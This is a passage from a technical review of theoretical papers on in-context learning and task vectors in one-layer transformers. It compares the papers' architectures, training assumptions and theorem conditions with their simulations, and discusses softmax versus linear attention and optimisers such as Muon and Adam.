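One could distinguish the two readings by subtracting from each function vector the average over all tasks in its format. If the remainders for one task align across formats, the formats share a single task direction, and the theory needs an extra term for the format. If they are still orthogonal, there would be no reason to expect training on questions to produce the vector that bare pairs require.

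## Premises about architecture, initialisation and training

The theorems also depend on which transformer they describe and how they train it. The table compares the four central papers.

| | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layout | Word stacked above label | Word stacked above label | Plain sequence of tokens | Plain sequence with position codes |
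| Attention | One layer, one head | One layer, one head | One layer, one head | One layer, one head, used twice |
| Trained weights | $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and the MLP's first matrix | Word parts of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, label part of the MLP's first matrix | $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | 13 position scores |
| MLP | ReLU | ReLU | None, despite the name | Hand-built and frozen |
| Residual stream | No | No | Yes | Yes |
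| Loss | Hinge | Cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy for the relation and the answer |
| Initialisation | Diagonal attention weights, random MLP | Diagonal attention weights, random MLP | Small random weights | Zero |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps | Gradient descent on a fixed sample | Gradient descent with one random perturbation |

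All four main theorems concern a single attention layer, though the wording in this literature can obscure that. In 2024, Bu and colleagues call their model a "two-layer transformer" in the introduction, counting attention and the MLP as separate layers, and a "one-layer Transformer" in the formal definition. In a language model, one layer contains both attention and an MLP.

### Stacking words above labels

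In the two 2024 papers, each column of the prompt contains a word and its label, so the model does not have to infer which label belongs to which word. Attention can compare the upper halves of the columns and pass on the lower halves.

Without stacking, the single layer in the 2025 model cannot use the order of the tokens before the query. Its input is a plain sequence with no positional information, and a token's score depends only on that token and the query. "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" and "Japan Paris France Tokyo China" therefore give exactly the same output. This does no harm when the task is naming capitals, because the answers identify the task in any order.

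Such a model could not solve the tasks of Li and colleagues. A prompt that labels sport $+1$ and politics $-1$ contains the same tokens as one that labels sport $-1$ and politics $+1$, but the right answers are opposite. To solve these tasks from a plain sequence, a transformer needs position information and usually an extra layer to move each word's features to the position of its label before matching. Using the stacked layout assumes that the features and labels are already paired.

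### Weights that training cannot change

In their 2024 model, Bu and colleagues fix several blocks of the weight matrices at zero, so attention can compare only words and the MLP can use only labels.

The zero blocks prevent the model from memorising labels and ignoring the demonstrations, because they let the query affect the output only by directing attention. A model that could read the query's features directly could memorise the labels, since in that paper's word model $\mu_k^+$ always goes with a positive label and $\mu_k^-$ with a negative one. In Li and colleagues' tasks, some prompts reverse the labels. In the simulation, so few words have a feature from the other concept that a model ignoring the demonstrations would give the right label about 99% of the time.

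The 2025 model has a residual stream and needs a different safeguard. The query "China" already contains a little of the task direction $a$. If training made $W_V$ amplify $a$ and attention could include the query, even the one-word prompt "China" would work, because $W_V$ would extract $a$ from the query and adding it back would give "Beijing".

Bu and colleagues avoid this shortcut by leaving the last token out of the attention sum. Attention in a language model normally includes the current position, so a more realistic theorem would have to show that the model still learns to use the demonstrations. The shortcut fails for words that belong to several tasks, and errors on those words push the model to use other tokens. But in the simulation, which has two tasks, half of all words belong to only one, and with many tasks the share is still about 37%.

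Huang and colleagues restrict training the most. They train only position scores, so the model can learn only fixed weights for the six or seven positions. A model trained on two demonstrations has no scores for a third. They also limit the model's outputs to relations in the first step and answers in the second, so it does not have to learn which kind of token to produce.

Pairwise attention also emerged in their less restricted experiments, which used a full attention matrix and a pretrained MLP. In the second step, the model paid some attention to the end marker as well as to the query subject. The marker contains no information, and the researchers suggest that the model uses it to balance the subject against the relation in the residual stream.

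### A head start for matching patterns

Li and colleagues initialise $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as diagonal matrices with entries $\delta \le 0.2$ in the rows for the input. Before training, the attention score between a demonstration $x_i$ and the query $x_q$ is therefore $\delta^2 x_i^\top x_q$, which is higher if they share a pattern. In their simulation, $\delta = 0.2$ and the patterns have norm 3, so a shared pattern adds 0.36 to the score and gives a matching demonstration about 1.4 times the initial attention weight of one that doesn't match.

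This head start is small, but it probably steers training away from the reversed solution, in which attention goes to the opposite label and the MLP reverses the label. In Bu and colleagues' 2024 model, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stay equal on average, the label part of the score is $\pm p_b^2\|b_k\|^2$. Training can't switch to the reversed solution because $p_b^2$ can't be negative.

The 2025 model starts from random weights and has no such advantage. In the simulation, the initial score between a task token $a$ and a query component along $a$ is typically about 0.00005 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The model can overcome a bad start because of how the score changes. Once attending to the task token helps, a gradient step raises this score in proportion to

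$$
\|W_K a\|^2 + \|W_Q a\|^2 .
$$

These squared lengths cannot be negative, and each starts at about 0.003, roughly 55 times the typical initial score, so a score that begins slightly below zero soon becomes positive. This is an advance on the 2024 papers, although it concerns a different task, in which attention has to find a task token instead of a matching label.

### A value matrix under the name of MLP

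In their 2025 model, Bu and colleagues use the term "MLP" for the value matrix $W_V$ alone. They fix the output matrix that follows it to the identity, and the appendix's bounds on the initial weights cover only $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The nonlinearity in the model comes from the softmax, the normalisation and the loss.

The normalisation divides the gradient for $W_V$ by the length of the attention output, so learning slows as the weights grow.

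The proof therefore has two phases. In the first, the random initial weights determine the length of the attention output. In the simulation, they turn a task direction of length 1 into a vector of length about 0.27, with a component of about 0.005 along the original direction. The length stays roughly constant for a while, so the task component $c$ grows by a similar amount at each step. In the second phase, as attention grows in step with the value matrix, its growth accelerates.

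In the second phase, the task component makes up most of the length, and each step becomes roughly

$$
c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{D}{c_t}
$$

for some constant $D$. Squaring both sides shows that $c^2$ grows by about $2D$ per step, so $c$ grows only like the square root of the training time. A real MLP would add another set of weights to track, and possibly other ways to solve the task.

### Does the simulation meet the theorem's conditions?

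The 2025 theorem assumes a set of inequalities called Condition 3.1, which share an unspecified constant $C$. The first is

$$
d \;\ge\; C M^2 \log\!\left(\frac{K'^2 N^2 M^2}{\delta}\right),
$$

where $d$ is the embedding dimension, $M$ the number of tokens before the query word, $K'$ the number of fillers and $N$ the number of training examples. The simulation uses $M = 30$, $K' = 100$ and $N = 200$. Even with $C = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, which would guarantee nothing, the right side is about 23,900. The simulation has 3,000 dimensions.

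Another inequality requires the number of tasks to be at least $C\log(1/\delta)$. With two tasks and $C = 1$, the failure probability $\delta$ must be at least 13.5%. The next table uses that value to check the other main settings.

| Setting | Required if $C = 1$ | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension | At least 25,700 | 3,000 |
| Learning rate of $W_V$ relative to attention | At least 0.0098 | 0.00001 |
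| Training examples | At least 14 | 200 |
| Fillers | At least 30 | 100 |
| Noise per dimension | At most 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Initial size of the entries of $W_V$ | At most 0.011 | 0.005 |

The first two settings miss their bounds by factors of about 9 and 1,000. Raising the dimension alone would not be enough, because at 25,700 dimensions the noise limit falls to 0.006, which the simulation's noise would exceed.

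The form of the first inequality suggests why the simulation works anyway. At the start, the task token gets about $1/M$ of the attention, or 0.033. The random value matrix also gives the output stray components along unrelated directions, each typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018, of its length. The logarithm allows for the largest of a very large number of these components, which could be around 0.1. The theorem has to exclude that worst case, but it doesn't arise in a typical run.

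The simulation shows that the difference between training on questions and training on prompts can appear well outside the theorem's conditions, which are probably stricter than necessary.

It also leaves some doubt about the negative result that training on prompts fails. In the proof, this failure comes from chance imbalances in the training sample. According to a lemma in the appendix, the number of examples for each combination of a task and a sign of $b_k$ is within 1% of the average, and for some combinations it is at least 0.5% away. Random sampling reliably meets the 1% bound only with well over 10,000 examples per combination, and the simulation has about 50. The 0.5% bound cannot keep holding if the sample grows while the number of tasks stays fixed. At a million examples per combination, the typical deviation is only 0.1%.

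Bu and colleagues also reuse the same sample at every step, whereas the two 2024 papers use new prompts each time. With new prompts, the imbalances would largely cancel out over thousands of steps, and training on prompts might do better than the theorem suggests. Bu and colleagues report the same failure under various settings, but all the settings they list use 200 examples. Repeating the simulation with new prompts at each step would show how much of the error comes from the fixed sample.

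### Long prompts can make softmax linear

Results about linear attention may apply to softmax more often than the difference between them suggests. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, treat a long prompt as a probability distribution over tokens instead of a list. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Gamma$. As the prompt gets longer, the output of softmax attention for a query $p_q$ approaches

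$$
W_V m + W_V\, \Gamma\, W_K^\top W_Q\, p_q .
$$

The output no longer contains an exponential and is a linear function of the query plus a constant. This is because multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential moves its centre without changing its shape, and the softmax-weighted average is the new centre.

Boursier and Boyer prove that the gradients also converge and that the similarity lasts throughout training. For any $\epsilon > 0$, if the prompts are long enough, gradient flow on the softmax model ends with a loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the infinite-prompt model. They use this to extend Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's linear regression result from linear attention to softmax attention. The proof covers inputs with any invertible covariance matrix, but it again assumes that inputs are stacked above answers and that training starts from specially structured weights.

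The theorem doesn't say how long the prompts must be, but a rough calculation shows that it depends heavily on how much the scores vary. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, the average of their exponentials over $L$ tokens has a typical relative error of

$$
\sqrt{\frac{e^{\tau^2}-1}{L}} .
$$

With 1,000 tokens, this is about 4% for $\tau = 1$ but 285% for $\tau = 3$. Reaching 4% with $\tau = 3$ would take about 4.7 million tokens. Attention concentrates only when scores differ greatly, and the linear approximation then needs extremely long prompts.

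The Gaussian assumption is also essential. In Li and colleagues' model, each input contains one of a limited set of patterns, and the share of attention on non-matching demonstrations doesn't depend on prompt length, so a longer prompt does not make the model linear. In Boursier and Boyer's regression simulations, linear attention, which suits the task, consistently did better than softmax attention, although the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

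### The optimiser can change what a model learns first

The theorems in the four central papers all use some form of gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and some now use the newer Muon. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares idealised versions of all three on the factual recall task of Nichani and colleagues, again with linear attention.

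Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix $G$ has a singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, in which the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ measure how strongly $G$ acts along different directions. Muon replaces $G$ by approximately $UV^\top$, so all these directions get steps of equal size. (The full optimiser applies this to a running average of gradients.)

Li, Di and colleagues find that, with $S$ subjects and a smaller number $R$ of relations, gradient descent takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subject to a given accuracy as to learn the relation, up to logarithmic factors. Under Muon, the ratio is roughly constant. In an example with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio was about 2 for gradient descent and close to 1 for Muon. The phase in which a model outputs a random capital therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

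Muon also keeps reducing the error quickly when accuracy is already high. With training time $T$, the error falls exponentially in a power of $T$ under Muon, whereas under gradient descent it falls like $1/(T\log T)$, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model's predictions become confident.

A theorem about task vectors under Adam would probably need to assume more than orthogonal embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings makes no difference to gradient descent or Muon, as long as the initial weights rotate with them. Bu and colleagues can therefore let their task directions point anywhere, provided the directions are orthogonal to each other. Adam adjusts each weight separately, so the orientation of the embeddings matters. In Li, Di and colleagues' idealised version of Adam, the model learns subjects and relations at about the same time with some sets of orthogonal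 embeddings, but learns the subjects first with others.

It is unclear whether Muon would help task vectors form. Li, Di and colleagues cite experiments in which a simplified Muon made it harder for models to discover representations shared across tasks. A task direction is a similar representation on a smaller scale, shared by all the words of one task. On the other hand, Muon might remove the need for separate learning rates in the 2025 model, whose simulation trains $W_V$ with a learning rate 100,000 times lower than that of the attention weights.

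### Where a task vector forms in a deeper model

A model with one attention layer can form a task vector in only one place. In GPT-J, the vector appears around layers 15 to 19 of 28, according to Bu and colleagues. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how the vector emerges in the deeper layers of a transformer.

A single head also has to use the same attention pattern to copy a label and to infer a task, although the two operations require different patterns. A language model can use different heads for them, so a theorem about a single head does not necessarily describe the whole model.

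The 2025 paper *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studied where task vectors form by training transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. Task vectors emerged under some conditions, but a model could also represent the task weakly or spread the information over several places. Adding a second loss that rewarded the model for solving a query using a vector at a chosen location produced stronger task vectors there and made the models more robust. Ordinary training of a deeper model therefore need not produce one strong, localised vector, even when the model learns the task.
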